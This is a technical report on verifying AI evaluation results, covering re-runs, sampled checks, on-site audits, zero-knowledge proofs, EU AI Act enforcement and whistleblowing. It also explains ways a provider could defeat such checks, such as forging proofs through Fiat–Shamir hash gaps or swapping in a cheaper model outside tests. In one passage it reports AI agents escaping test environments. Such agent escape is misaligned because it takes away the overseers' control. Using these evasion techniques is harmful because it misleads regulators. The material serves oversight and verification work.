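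These figures are for a provider that changes its model throughout. The score is an average over many tokens, so one altered word might barely affect it. To verify a particular answer, the checker should look at the gap for each token as well as the average.

### Testing an old log

A re-run could help the engineer check old replies, which rarely match the output of FlashProve's integer model in full. Token-DiFR works with ordinary replies and allows for rounding differences. If the log behind the score of 62 contains the prompts, replies, settings and seeds, a checker could test whether the released model produced those replies.

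If the replies don't fit the released model, the checker could try earlier versions that the company saved. A close match would show which version produced the 62. Versions from nearby points in training might be hard to tell apart, but a version from before the company trained the model to refuse such requests should look very different.

Without the seeds, the checker can still measure how probable each token was. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method requires roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some changes, including quantization. A dishonest provider can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature. If the original test always picked the highest-scoring token, as many tests do, there are no seeds to record.

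The engineer probably couldn't make the check herself, because it requires the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues state that outsiders can't use their method on a provider that keeps its weights closed. Someone inside the company, or an evaluator the company gives access to, could do it. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the weights supplied are the released ones, for example by comparing their hash with a public register.

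Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, tested another way to identify a model, using the scores it assigns to every possible next token. They compared these scores on 50,000 three-token sequences. The differences added up to at most 10.91 when they reran the same model, and to at least 471 after a single step of fine-tuning. A checker could therefore identify a model by comparing its scores with a trusted list, without holding the weights. But the company would have to supply all the scores, which chat services don't normally show, and the checker would have to hide which sequences were tests. Otherwise the company could use the right model only for those. The fine-tuning results also come from small public models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

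### Sampling a few steps of the computation

A checker without the weights can instead ask the company to reveal a small part of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe a protocol that starts with a public commitment to the weights. The company runs the model and commits to every internal value in a Merkle tree. The checker then picks one output value at random and asks for all the values that feed into it, along with the weights on those connections. The checker recomputes the output value as

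a = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …),

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the earlier values, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and φ is a fixed function. The checker next picks one of the earlier values at random and repeats the process, layer by layer, until the path reaches the input.

On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.44. On the same computer, the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a zero-knowledge proof. The 5.8 milliseconds don't include running the model, and FlashProve is now much faster than zkLLM, but a sampled check still adds very little work.

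This method is faster, but its guarantee is much weaker. Two models that behave differently tend to have different internal values in many places, so checking a random path will usually reveal that the company has switched models. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the version it came from and found measurable differences on the paths they tested. They also tried and failed to forge internal values that would pass the check, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

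A cheat who changes a single value is much harder to catch. Some layers of Llama-2-7B are at least 4,096 values wide, so a random path has at most a one in 4,096 chance of finding the altered value. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 12,300 paths, or about 42 GB for one answer at 3.4 MB per path. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. Their protocol is better suited to catching a provider that regularly serves a cheaper model than to proving that a model gave one particular answer.

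It is also a poor fit for closed models, because about half of each proof is the model's weights and the hashes that authenticate them. One proof reveals far less than a thousandth of Llama-2-7B's weights, but an outsider could collect more of them with every proof. The proofs also reveal the model's internal values. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero knowledge, which would make the proofs slower.

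Another protocol in the same paper could help if the company and an evaluator disagree about an answer. Both run the model and commit to their internal values, and a referee looks for the first step where those values differ. The referee checks the middle of the computation, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds, after which the referee recomputes a single step to see who is right. This assumes at least one side is honest. Both sides would also have to use identical arithmetic, or the first difference might only be a rounding error.

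### How the methods compare

The table compares these methods with zero-knowledge proofs, using FlashProve as the example.

| | Secure hardware | Re-run | Sampled checks | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine | The checker | Whoever vouches for the weight commitment | Whoever vouches for the weight commitment |
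| What is revealed | The result and hashes of the model and test | The weights, prompts and replies, but only to the checker | Some weights and internal values, with the prompt and reply | The architecture, prompt and reply |
| Cost | About 48 times ordinary inference in one prototype; perhaps 5 times with suitable graphics cards | One pass over the text, usually cheaper than generating it | Milliseconds beyond running the model | Less than one cent per 1,024-token request in a batch, after a 39-minute commitment |
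| Maturity | Hardware on sale; safety tests at prototype stage | Public code; usable now on open models | Research prototype | Research prototype for short texts and an integer version of the model |

For a closed model, a re-run by a trusted checker is probably the most practical of these methods, because it needs no special hardware and can test old records. But both the company and the recipient must trust the checker with the weights, or at least trust the checker to use them on the company's premises.

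### An evaluator on the company's premises

The simplest alternative is for an accredited evaluator to visit the company and run the test there. The weights and the model's answers stay on the company's machines, and the evaluator leaves with a score and a signed report. The recipient has to believe that the evaluator is competent and honest, and that the company showed the evaluator the right model.

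A visit can settle several parts of the engineer's allegation. The evaluator could hash the weights on the machines that serve customers and compare the result with the hash in the internal log. If the hashes match, the evaluator could run the 100 tasks under the settings in the public report and then under those in the log. Scores of 31 and 62, respectively, would suggest that the settings explain the discrepancy. If both runs gave about 62, there would be strong reason to doubt the published figure.

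On-site evaluation reveals more than any proof when the dispute depends on judgement. A biologist can read the answers and decide whether the grading program passed useless ones. The evaluator can reword a question that the model refused, or ask the staff why they chose a particular setting. A proof of inference can establish exactly which answer the model gave, but not whether the test used the right question. Agent tasks are another good reason for a visit, because they are too long for today's proofs.

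The main risk is that the company prepares a well-behaved model for the evaluator. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a more demanding arrangement for rival states that could also reduce this risk. Devices on the data centre's network would continuously record hashes of what its machines send and receive. Inspectors would later choose records at random, and the data centre's owner would have to supply the full records to computers in an isolated room on the site. Those computers would run the selected work again, and only a result in an agreed format could leave the room. The company couldn't easily prepare for the inspection, because it would have committed to the records before knowing which ones the inspectors would choose.

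Under the proposal, several computers from different suppliers would run the same checks and compare results, so no single chip would have to be trusted. Guards, cameras or sensors would monitor the equipment. The proposal is still a working draft, and most of it would be excessive for one complaint about a test score, but a regulator on an ordinary visit could still choose earlier records at random to check. The draft also recommends agreeing in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, since a software error can look the same as cheating.

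After a visit, outsiders have only the evaluator's word. A journalist or a foreign regulator can't repeat the test, and might reasonably doubt an evaluator whom the company chose and paid. A proof helps here because sceptics can check it for themselves. The evaluator could do the work that needs judgement and ask the company for proofs of the few answers that matter most.

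## Deciding who produces the proof

Proving that the model scores 62 requires running a prover on the company's weights. The engineer could try to run it herself, or the company could run it. An authority or an auditor could also order the proof, or establish the same fact another way. Who runs the prover affects the risk to the engineer and the value of the result, but not the mathematics.

### The employee as prover

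To prove the score of a model as large as Maverick, the engineer would need:

- the complete integer version of the weights, with the secret random values behind any hiding commitment;
- the 100 tasks, the full prompts and the test settings;
- a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, in a computer with about 290 GB of main memory, which are the requirements that Help Net Security gives for FlashProve;
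- a prover that works with the company's architecture.

The hardware is the easiest of these to get. Committing to the weights and proving 100 short answers would take about an hour on one rented card. Someone would also have to adapt the software to her employer's model, which could take much longer.

The weights are the main difficulty. If the engineer copies them to a rented machine, she makes the transfer that the proof was meant to avoid. For a model with 400 billion parameters stored at four bits each, that means copying about 200 GB. If she runs the prover on the company's machines, the weights stay where they are, but she still uses them, the test material and the hardware for a purpose nobody approved. A zero-knowledge proof limits what the recipient learns, but it doesn't change how the prover got access to the weights.

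The engineer's job may entitle her to read the log and send prompts to the model, but running an unapproved program over every weight could exceed her authorisation even if her account technically allows it. A law that protects her report may not protect the way she obtained her evidence. She should talk to a lawyer before doing anything like this, because she can't undo the access afterwards.

She should also expect the company to find out. A company that worries about theft probably logs who reads its weights and which jobs run on its graphics cards. An hour-long job that reads the whole model and writes nearly two gigabytes of unfamiliar output looks a lot like theft. Trying to conceal it would make matters worse and let the company talk about her conduct instead of the score. Even without logs, the proof itself narrows the list of suspects, because few people could have made it.

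These are large risks for a fairly small gain. Even if she produced valid proofs of a 62 under the published settings, the regulator would still have to ask the company for a reference hash or a test, unless her proofs used a commitment that the company had already published for the released model. The regulator could have asked for either based on just her account and a commitment to the log. She can make that commitment in minutes from a file she is already allowed to read.

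Nobody appears to have documented a whistleblower case that rested on a proof of inference, though FlashProve is too recent for the lack of cases to mean much. Faster provers won't remove the access problem, because even a prover a thousand times faster would still need the weights. The problem disappears only if the weights are public or the company already makes proofs in its ordinary work. If the company already makes them, the engineer only needs to tell the regulator which proof to ask for.

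### The company as prover

The company has the weights, tasks, hardware and engineers needed to produce the proof. It may be glad to do so if the model really scores 31, preferably with tasks and settings it chooses, but it has a strong incentive to claim that the request is impractical if the model scores 62.

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe how a more cooperative audit might work. An auditing company sends a financial institution a letter asking for evidence that its credit scores come from the approved model. The institution's own architect and machine-learning engineer choose the proof protocol, and the audit ends in a finding of "compliant" or "non compliant". This works because the institution declared its model beforehand and has to satisfy the auditor. An AI company accused of misreporting a score may have declared nothing and may have no obligation to prove anything. The regulator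 should also choose the tasks, settings and grader itself rather than let an accused company decide what to prove.

If a company had no earlier obligation to produce a proof, its refusal shows very little, because the company can truthfully say that the proof would take engineering work and may be right that no law requires it to try.

### Duties accepted before a dispute

A company's refusal to produce a proof is stronger evidence if the company made a binding commitment before anyone knew there would be a dispute. A commitment to the model's weights, recorded at release in a public register, for example, would stop the company from proving a score for a different model.

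An append-only evaluation log would cover the tests themselves. Each time the test system ran, it would add an entry with hashes of the weights, the task list, the settings and the results. Every day the company would send an outside body the root of a Merkle tree over all the entries. The company couldn't later delete or alter an entry without contradicting a root the outside body already held. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a session led by Anjay Friedman of RAND on the closely related problem of logging a model's inputs and outputs so that someone can later sample and recompute them.

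An investigator can't tell from hashes alone which one to ask about. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore suggests that the owner of a data centre also supply a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes contains. The investigator doesn't have to trust the manifest, because they would discover a false label when the owner had to produce the file.

The company could still run a test without logging it, so the log wouldn't solve the completeness problem. But it would strengthen an insider's evidence. Suppose the engineer lodged a commitment to a test record from 3 March, and the company's evaluation log shows no test that day. If investigators later find the file on the company's servers and it matches her commitment, the company will have to explain the missing entry as well as the score.

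The company would also need a duty to answer challenges. When an authority names an entry, the company would have to open it within a fixed time and then prove the result or let someone reproduce it. Song suggests a version of this for commercial services, in which the provider commits to its responses and later proves about 1% of them, chosen at random. In Song's test with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, generating a reply took 5.5 seconds and proving it took about 570, so proving one reply in a hundred would take about as much computation as generating all hundred.

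Random selection can catch a company that cheats routinely, but it is a poor way to investigate one particular test. If the provider had committed to the 100 answers behind the score of 62, a 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them and practically no chance of including enough to check the score. With a tip from the engineer, the authority could name all 100 entries.

The duty also has to cover repeated requests. Solberg points out that when a model chooses its words partly at random, a server could refuse to answer until the client's random number produces a reply the company likes. If the model gives a dangerous answer nine times out of ten, the company would need ten attempts on average to get a harmless one, and an authority that saw only the final proof would draw the wrong conclusion. Solberg suggests counting refusals and sending the random number only after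 the server has committed to answering.

### What a failure to prove shows

Once the company has such duties, a failure to produce a proof becomes evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an honest company would also fail:

odds after the failure = odds before × (chance that a dishonest company fails ÷ chance that an honest one fails).

Suppose the regulator starts with a 20% suspicion (odds of 0.25) that the company misreported its score, and that a dishonest company would fail 90% of challenges and an honest one 5%. After one failure, the odds are 0.25 × 90/5 = 4.5, or a probability of 82%. If an honest company would instead fail 60% of challenges, the probability rises only to 27%.

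At present, honest companies could fail very often to produce a proof. Ordinary replies rarely match an integer model's in full, so a company that had to prove its old answers word for word would nearly always fail, whether or not it was honest. It would be more sensible to require a fresh run of the integer version, or a re-run of the old test within stated limits. Even then, an honest prover has to stop on the few prompts that push a value out of range. Solberg notes that anyone can confirm this by running the model if its weights are public. The regulator would need someone with access to confirm it if the weights are secret. Honest companies can also fail because their machines break down or they lose files.

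Song sets a target that would make failures much more informative. An honest service should fail to prove no more than about one response in a million, even when someone has written the prompt to cause a failure. At that rate, the chance of an honest service failing even once in 100 responses would be about one in 10,000. The design also includes public refusal rules and a public log of outages, which would help outsiders tell a breakdown from a refusal. These are goals for a research prototype, and no commercial service has shown that it can meet them.

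A company may also have a legitimate reason to limit challenges. Song argues that if a proof's success depends on the model's hidden internal values, someone who sends enough prompts and notes which proofs fail can learn something about those values. This is a reasonable objection to unlimited challenges from the public, but a much weaker one to 100 challenges from an authority that keeps the results confidential.

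The draft on verification between rival states has a useful approach to failures that could be either malfunctions or cheating. The checks lose much of their deterrent effect if a cheat can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if the other side treats every bug as cheating. The draft therefore proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its usual false alarms, and agreeing on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. In the engineer's case, the steps could be a second attempt at the proof, then a re-run by an evaluator at the company, then a search for the original records.

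A rule can also penalise the refusal itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a verifier could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the lack of cooperation as a procedural violation. The procedural rule seems fairer for a dispute about a test score. The company would have to supply a proof or allow a test, and if it did neither, the regulator could penalise it without first deciding whether the model scores 62. An honest company with a broken prover could still comply by allowing the test.

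### An authority that can order the evidence

The engineer can leave the computation to others and give an authority the date of the test, the system that holds the log, the name of the file, the settings, and her commitment. The authority obtains the record by order and checks it against the commitment. It can then demand a proof or run a test. She still takes a risk by reporting, but she doesn't have to use the weights or carry away any files.

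But requesting that file by name could expose her if few people have opened it. The authority could instead ask for every record of biological testing on that model over several months, then use her salt to find the file that matches her commitment. To the company, this would look much more like a routine inquiry.

The European Commission has powers of this kind over providers of general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the relevant parts of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and any additional information needed to show that a provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office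 can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

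These powers suit the engineer's case. The AI Office could demand the log, the task list behind the published 31, and the settings of both tests. If the company replied that no test had given 62, and the log later turned up and matched her commitment, the company could be fined for the false reply. It is less clear whether "additional information" includes a cryptographic proof that the company would have to create, but this may not matter much, since the AI Office can run the test itself.

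### What the Commission has done with its powers

So far the Commission has mainly sent requests for information. Mätzler, who represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Mondaq gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

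Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may matter legally. Mondaq explains that, under the rules for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. If the request comes by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. An authority that wanted the engineer's log would therefore do better to request it by formal decision, which is harder to ignore.

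ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission went further on 6 November, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had escaped from test environments, which models were involved, and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its earlier requests for information. She said that such requests were always the first step and that formal investigations were possible. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 or asked any company for a cryptographic proof.

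Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies are required to report them, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. An employee with a dated record could help fill these gaps. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office should therefore be better able than many agencies to understand a technical report.

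The Commission's powers may not reach every model. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. The engineer's complaint concerns a released model, which helps if the company offers it in the EU. If the 62 came from a version that never left the laboratory, the company would have a stronger argument that the Commission can't investigate.

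### How the order could play out

The table shows what the main outcomes would suggest if the AI Office obtained the company's records and then tested the released model under the published settings.

| Outcome | What it suggests | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The log matches her commitment and shows 62 | The record is probably genuine, but the model or the settings may differ from those in the public report | Compare the settings and the hashes of the weights |
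| The company's log shows 31 and doesn't match | Someone changed the file, or she committed to something else | Look for backups and other versions |
| The company says it has no such log | Deletion, routine expiry or a mistaken report | Check the rules for keeping records and interview the test team |
| The new test gives about 62 | The published 31 was probably wrong for those settings | Ask who knew about the 62 before publication |
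| The new test gives about 31 | The 62 probably came from other settings or an earlier version | Repeat the test with the settings in her log |

As with any on-site test, the evaluator would also have to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

### Standing audits and whistleblower programmes

An authority starting from nothing might need months to get qualified people into the company. Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors who would already have secure access. They recommend that all developers of leading models meet at least the lowest of their four assurance levels, which they describe as the peak of current practice. They set the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

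The proposal combines periodic assessments and automated monitoring with extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. A credible report that a published score was wrong could reasonably trigger a review too. The auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, so they could run the 100 tasks under both groups of settings. The company would have a chance to correct factual errors and could use it to explain the 62.

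The engineer should be careful about approaching an auditor directly. Under the proposal, the full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and to regulators only in some cases. Unless the auditor had clear rules for protecting sources, what the engineer said might reach her employer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper that Miles Brundage also co-wrote, treats whistleblowers as part of the verification system. The paper describes six largely independent ways to check whether a state is complying with an agreement. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use external devices that monitor the chips, and the others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The paper calls whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, while it predicts that states will be able to evade the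 hardware methods until much more research is done. However, the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible.

The paper also separates checking a party's declared activities from finding hidden ones. A proof of inference helps with declared activities, because a company can use it to prove the score of a model it has registered. The proof can't reveal a test that the company left out of its records, but an employee who saw the test can.

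That possibility could deter a company from hiding a result, even if nobody ever ran a prover. The draft on rival states uses a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the expected gain. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost of hiding the 62 would be at most €60 million. If employees trusted the reporting channel enough to raise that chance to 50%, that maximum would rise to €300 million.

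## Checking a proof on receipt

Whoever produces the proof, the recipient gets a few files and a program that accepts or rejects them. Running the program takes seconds or minutes. Working out what an accepted proof means for the engineer's allegation takes longer, and the recipient is more likely to make a mistake at this step.

### Seven steps

A regulator, an auditor or a newsroom with technical help can follow the same procedure:

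1. *Read the exact statement.* Staff write down in plain words which commitment, prompts, settings and outputs the proof is about. Solberg notes that Sable's statement concerns token numbers, not text, so recipients have to convert the text themselves. A readable transcript that arrives with the proof might not match the numbers.
2. *Get the weight commitment from an independent source.* A public register would be best. The same goes for any lookup tables and constants the verifier needs. A journalist who asks the company about a commitment also reveals that somebody has a proof.
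3. *Build the verifier from reviewed code.* The code should come from its developers, not from whoever sent the proof. Staff should note the version and look for faults that people have reported since its release, especially with FlashProve, which nobody maintains.
4. *Run it.* A computer with no network connection is safest. An online checking service would receive the prompts and answers, and could expose the source.
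5. *Check which tokens, tasks and dates the proof covers.* An outside timestamp doesn't show when the company first ran the test. If the regulator supplied a random number for the proof, the proof must be newer than that number.
6. *Compare the proved statement with the allegation.* Staff can underline every word of the allegation that the proof doesn't support, such as "released" or "knew".
7. *Seek the missing parts by other means.* These include a request for records, a visit by an evaluator and interviews with the test team.

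In the fourth step, staff should also test that the verifier rejects altered files. They can change one token of the reply and run the verifier again, then restore the token, substitute a different commitment and run it once more. Both runs should fail. The second should fail quickly in Sable, which compares the commitments before doing any heavy computation. If an altered file passes, the verifier is broken or is checking something other than what the staff think. A rejection rules out only crude faults, because a competent forger would calculate false values that pass.

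A second verifier is worth running if one exists. Sable has a Python reference verifier that takes 94 seconds to check a proof its faster verifier checks in 19. FlashProve also has a slow reference verifier, and Song has verifiers in Rust and Python. If the same team wrote both programs, a misunderstanding may affect both, but a typing error is less likely to.

Staff should keep the proof, the commitment, the verifier's source code and a record of every command, because the proof file alone may not be enough to explain the result if someone later doubts it. zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, writes that if a verifier accepted a bad proof of an ordinary program, investigators would have commitments and a few opened values, which are "usually nonsensical numbers". Working out what went wrong could take a long time or be impossible.

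### Reading a soundness figure

Developers usually state soundness error as a power of two. An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is about one in a trillion, and Sable's figure of 2⁻¹⁰³ is about one in 10³¹. The two figures measure different things, so the smaller one isn't necessarily better.

Song's 2⁻⁴⁰ already allows for a cheat who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts over the whole life of a service. Solberg's 2⁻¹⁰³ applies to each hash that a cheat computes, so a recipient has to multiply it by the number of hashes. Computing 2⁶⁴ hashes at a trillion a second would take about seven months, and the chance of success would then be

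2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰³ = 2⁻³⁹,

or about one in 550 billion. That is close to Song's figure, although Sable's covers a much stricter statement, because by default Song's system tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. The setting matters too. Song's complete proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters used a mode with an error of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, which also relies on a random number from outside.

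Both figures rest on assumptions. Solberg's analysis treats the hash function's outputs as random, and assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash and that the committed weights are whole numbers between −127 and 127. If any fall outside that range, sums inside the model could wrap round, and the theorem no longer applies. Anyone can check the range for a public model by recomputing the commitment. For a closed model, the company computes the commitment, and a Sable proof doesn't check the range. Solberg suggests a separate one-time proof for each model. It would need about 33 billion lookups, less than 5% of the number in Sable's largest proof, but he hasn't built it. Until someone does, even leaving aside the leak of the weights, a regulator can't rely on the 2⁻¹⁰³ figure for a closed model whose owner may be cheating.

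The largest assumption is that the verifier's code does what the mathematics describes. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the code contains an exploitable fault and that the prover has found it. A false statement then passes with a probability of about

1/1,000 + 2⁻⁴⁰,

which is one in 1,000 for all practical purposes. Improving 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰³ changes nothing that a regulator would notice, while an expert who spends a week reading the code might reduce the risk considerably. The one in 1,000 is invented, and for new research code it could be too low. zkSecurity's *Introducing clean, a formal verification DSL for ZK circuits in Lean4* calls zero-knowledge circuits, the systems of equations behind such proofs, "full of bugs".

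### When the hash leaves something out

Many faults of this kind involve the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the verifier's questions with a hash. They occur when the hash doesn't cover everything it should. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* distinguishes a weak version, which hashes the prover's opening message but not the claim, from a strong version, which hashes both.

The matrix product from the sumcheck explanation shows why this matters. Its correct rows were (19, 22) and (43, 50), which gave 100 at the position the verifier checked, row 2 and column 3 of the extended matrix. Suppose a hash chooses that position but doesn't cover the claimed product. A cheating prover can then learn the position before choosing her product. She could claim the rows (19, 24) and (43, 51), which also give 100 at that position, and carry out every later step honestly. The verifier would accept the false product,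 and the soundness figure would be irrelevant because the cheating doesn't depend on an unlikely event.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reported this type of fault in Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The security firm calls them zkVMs, meaning provers that can handle ordinary computer programs. The six systems didn't always include the public claims in the hash before drawing the questions, so an attacker could prove mathematically impossible statements.

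Two of the six, Expander and Jolt, are relevant to AI models. Polyhedra Network promotes Expander for verifying AI, together with a tool called zkPyTorch. Jolt is the basis of Jolt Atlas, the lookup-based prover for machine-learning models, so a recipient of a Jolt Atlas proof should ask whether its code ever had the same fault. In a proof about a model, the public claim could be the reply or the score of 62.

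A hash can also cover the claim but omit one of the prover's later messages. In the same sumcheck example, a cheat who claimed 106 instead of 100 was caught because she couldn't predict that X would be 4. If the hash omitted her polynomial, she would know X before choosing it and could send 40 + 26X. This polynomial gives 40 at X = 0 and 66 at X = 1, which add up to the false 106, and it gives 144 at X = 4, as the true polynomial does.

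Hashing the missing values before drawing the question repairs both faults. The repair usually changes only a few lines of code, but it changes every question that follows. An honest proof made with the old version will therefore fail the repaired verifier, and the prover has to make it again. A recipient who can't get a new proof shouldn't go back to the faulty verifier to make the old one pass.

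Developers test for known kinds of cheating. Song reports that the system rejected all 14 forms of cheating in one set of tests. Solberg tried two forgeries against a component he is building for shorter proofs, and the checks rejected both. These tests are useful, but they cover only attacks that the developer thought of. An independent audit would be better evidence if it covered the version of the verifier that the recipient is running. It should also cover the parts specific to machine learning, such as rounding rules and lookup tables, because an audit of the underlying general-purpose library could miss mistakes in them.

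### A program that predicts its own questions

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published an attack that works even against the strong version of Fiat–Shamir. It targets a proof system based on GKR, a 2008 protocol that uses sumcheck to work backwards through a computation from output to input.

Normally, a cheating prover can't choose which point the verifier will check. The attack gets around this by making the program being proved compute the same hash and work out which point that will be. The program then returns an output that differs from the one the prover claims but matches it at that point, so the proof passes although the claimed output is false. The researchers also showed how to convert any program into one that gives the same results but allows a false proof of an output the attacker chooses.

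The result challenges the usual assumption that a hash behaves like a random function, since a program can compute a real hash but couldn't predict a truly random one. In *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that such idealised assumptions can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect practical attacks, because the situations involved are still "highly contrived". He notes that researchers have published dozens of papers on weaknesses in the method since 1986.

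Schneier's view seems reasonable for a proof about an AI model, with one precaution. The attack needs a specially built program. In Sable, an independent registry would fix the program, so a cheat could choose only the weights and the prompt. She would have to find weights that made an ordinary-looking model compute the hash, and nobody appears to have shown how to do that. But if the prover also supplies the program, such as a custom grader for the 100 tasks, she could hide a trick in it. The regulator should choose the grader or have someone read it line by line.

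Designers can also choose a hash that is too complex for the program to compute. A regulator who takes part in the proof can avoid the problem altogether by supplying fresh random questions, as in the original interactive protocols. But the resulting record would convince only the regulator, and the software would have to support this mode.

### How far formal verification reaches

A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical argument step by step. Anthropic and its collaborators used one called Lean to state and prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Machine-checked proofs are much less likely to contain a gap than a long proof on paper, but these cover only part of the system. The table combines the accounts by Help Net Security, Ticong and Infobae.

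| Part of FlashProve | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The protocol, as written in Lean | Machine-checked proofs of the three properties |
| The slow verifier, written in Lean | A machine-checked proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers |
| The fast verifier, written in C++ | Agreement with the Lean verifier on every test proof |
| The prover | Ordinary testing and review |
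| The match between paper, Lean protocol and running code | Reading by people; Anthropic doesn't promise that all three agree |

The verifiers matter most to a recipient, because a faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement. A faulty prover could leak the company's weights, but that is a risk for whoever makes the proof. The two verifiers have agreed on every proof the developers tried, but a forger would look for the rare input on which they differ. It would therefore be sensible to use the C++ verifier for routine checks and the Lean one for any proof that might be used in court or in a major news story.

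The last row is easy to overlook. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people care about. Suppose someone wrote the theorem as "if the verifier accepts, some weights produce this reply" and forgot to require that the weights match the commitment. Lean would accept a correct proof of that theorem, even though the theorem would be nearly useless. Someone therefore has to compare the definitions with the protocol and the code. FlashProve's repository includes an interactive viewer to help with this.

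Other developers give similar warnings. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues produced a Lean formalisation of VEIL, a method of adding zero knowledge to existing proof systems, mainly with Anthropic's Claude models under human supervision. They state in *VEIL* that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match the paper or any implementation, and that people must audit the match. Their co-author Rothblum also worked on the 2025 attack. Dalal adds in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the formalisation isn't a suitable substitute for thorough peer review, which the paper's thirty pages of new arguments had not yet had. But he considers it strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions.

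The paper on Song's system labels each technical claim to show whether it rests on a Lean proof, an ordinary mathematical proof, a measurement, an estimate or an assumption, or is still open. These labels are more useful to a recipient than the system's count of 696 machine-checked Lean declarations, which is little evidence that the declarations are the right ones. An expert preparing a report for a court could label claims the same way.

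Researchers have begun to connect production code to such theorems by translating Rust programs into Lean. So far they have translated cryptographic building blocks. This method would help most with a program like FlashProve's fast verifier, which people actually run.

### Explaining the result to a judge or an editor

Judges and editors can't read a 19 MB proof the way they can read an email that contains the figure 62. They depend on an expert to explain what the file establishes and why they should believe it.

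In American federal courts, Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The party that offers the expert has to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied the methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that a judge may consider. A proof of inference would do better on some than on others:

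- *Can others test the method?* Yes. The opposing expert can run the same verifier on the same file.
- *Has it had peer review?* The main components, such as sumcheck and Merkle trees, have had decades of it. The complete systems for large models are very new.
- *What is its error rate?* The soundness figure is a mathematical bound for correct code. Nobody has measured how often the software wrongly accepts a proof.
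- *Do specialists generally accept it?* Cryptographers accept the general approach, but they have had little time to examine a system that appeared in November 2026.

Some state courts put more weight on the last question. California courts ask whether a new scientific technique has gained general acceptance among the relevant scientists, which could matter in a case under SB 53. A party can authenticate a copied file with a written certificate, but that shortcut wouldn't help much here because a zero-knowledge proof isn't a copy.

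No court is widely known to have considered a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model. A filing in a lower court could easily have gone unnoticed, but FlashProve is so recent that a dispute about a proof from a model that large has hardly had time to arise. The first judge to consider such a proof would probably spend more time on the commitment and the software than on the theory.

The expert also has to avoid the common mistake of reading a proof's error probability as the probability that the company is innocent. An error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ means that a false statement about the computation would pass the check at most about once in a trillion attempts, if the assumptions hold and the code is correct. It has no bearing on whether the model is the released one or whether the managers knew.

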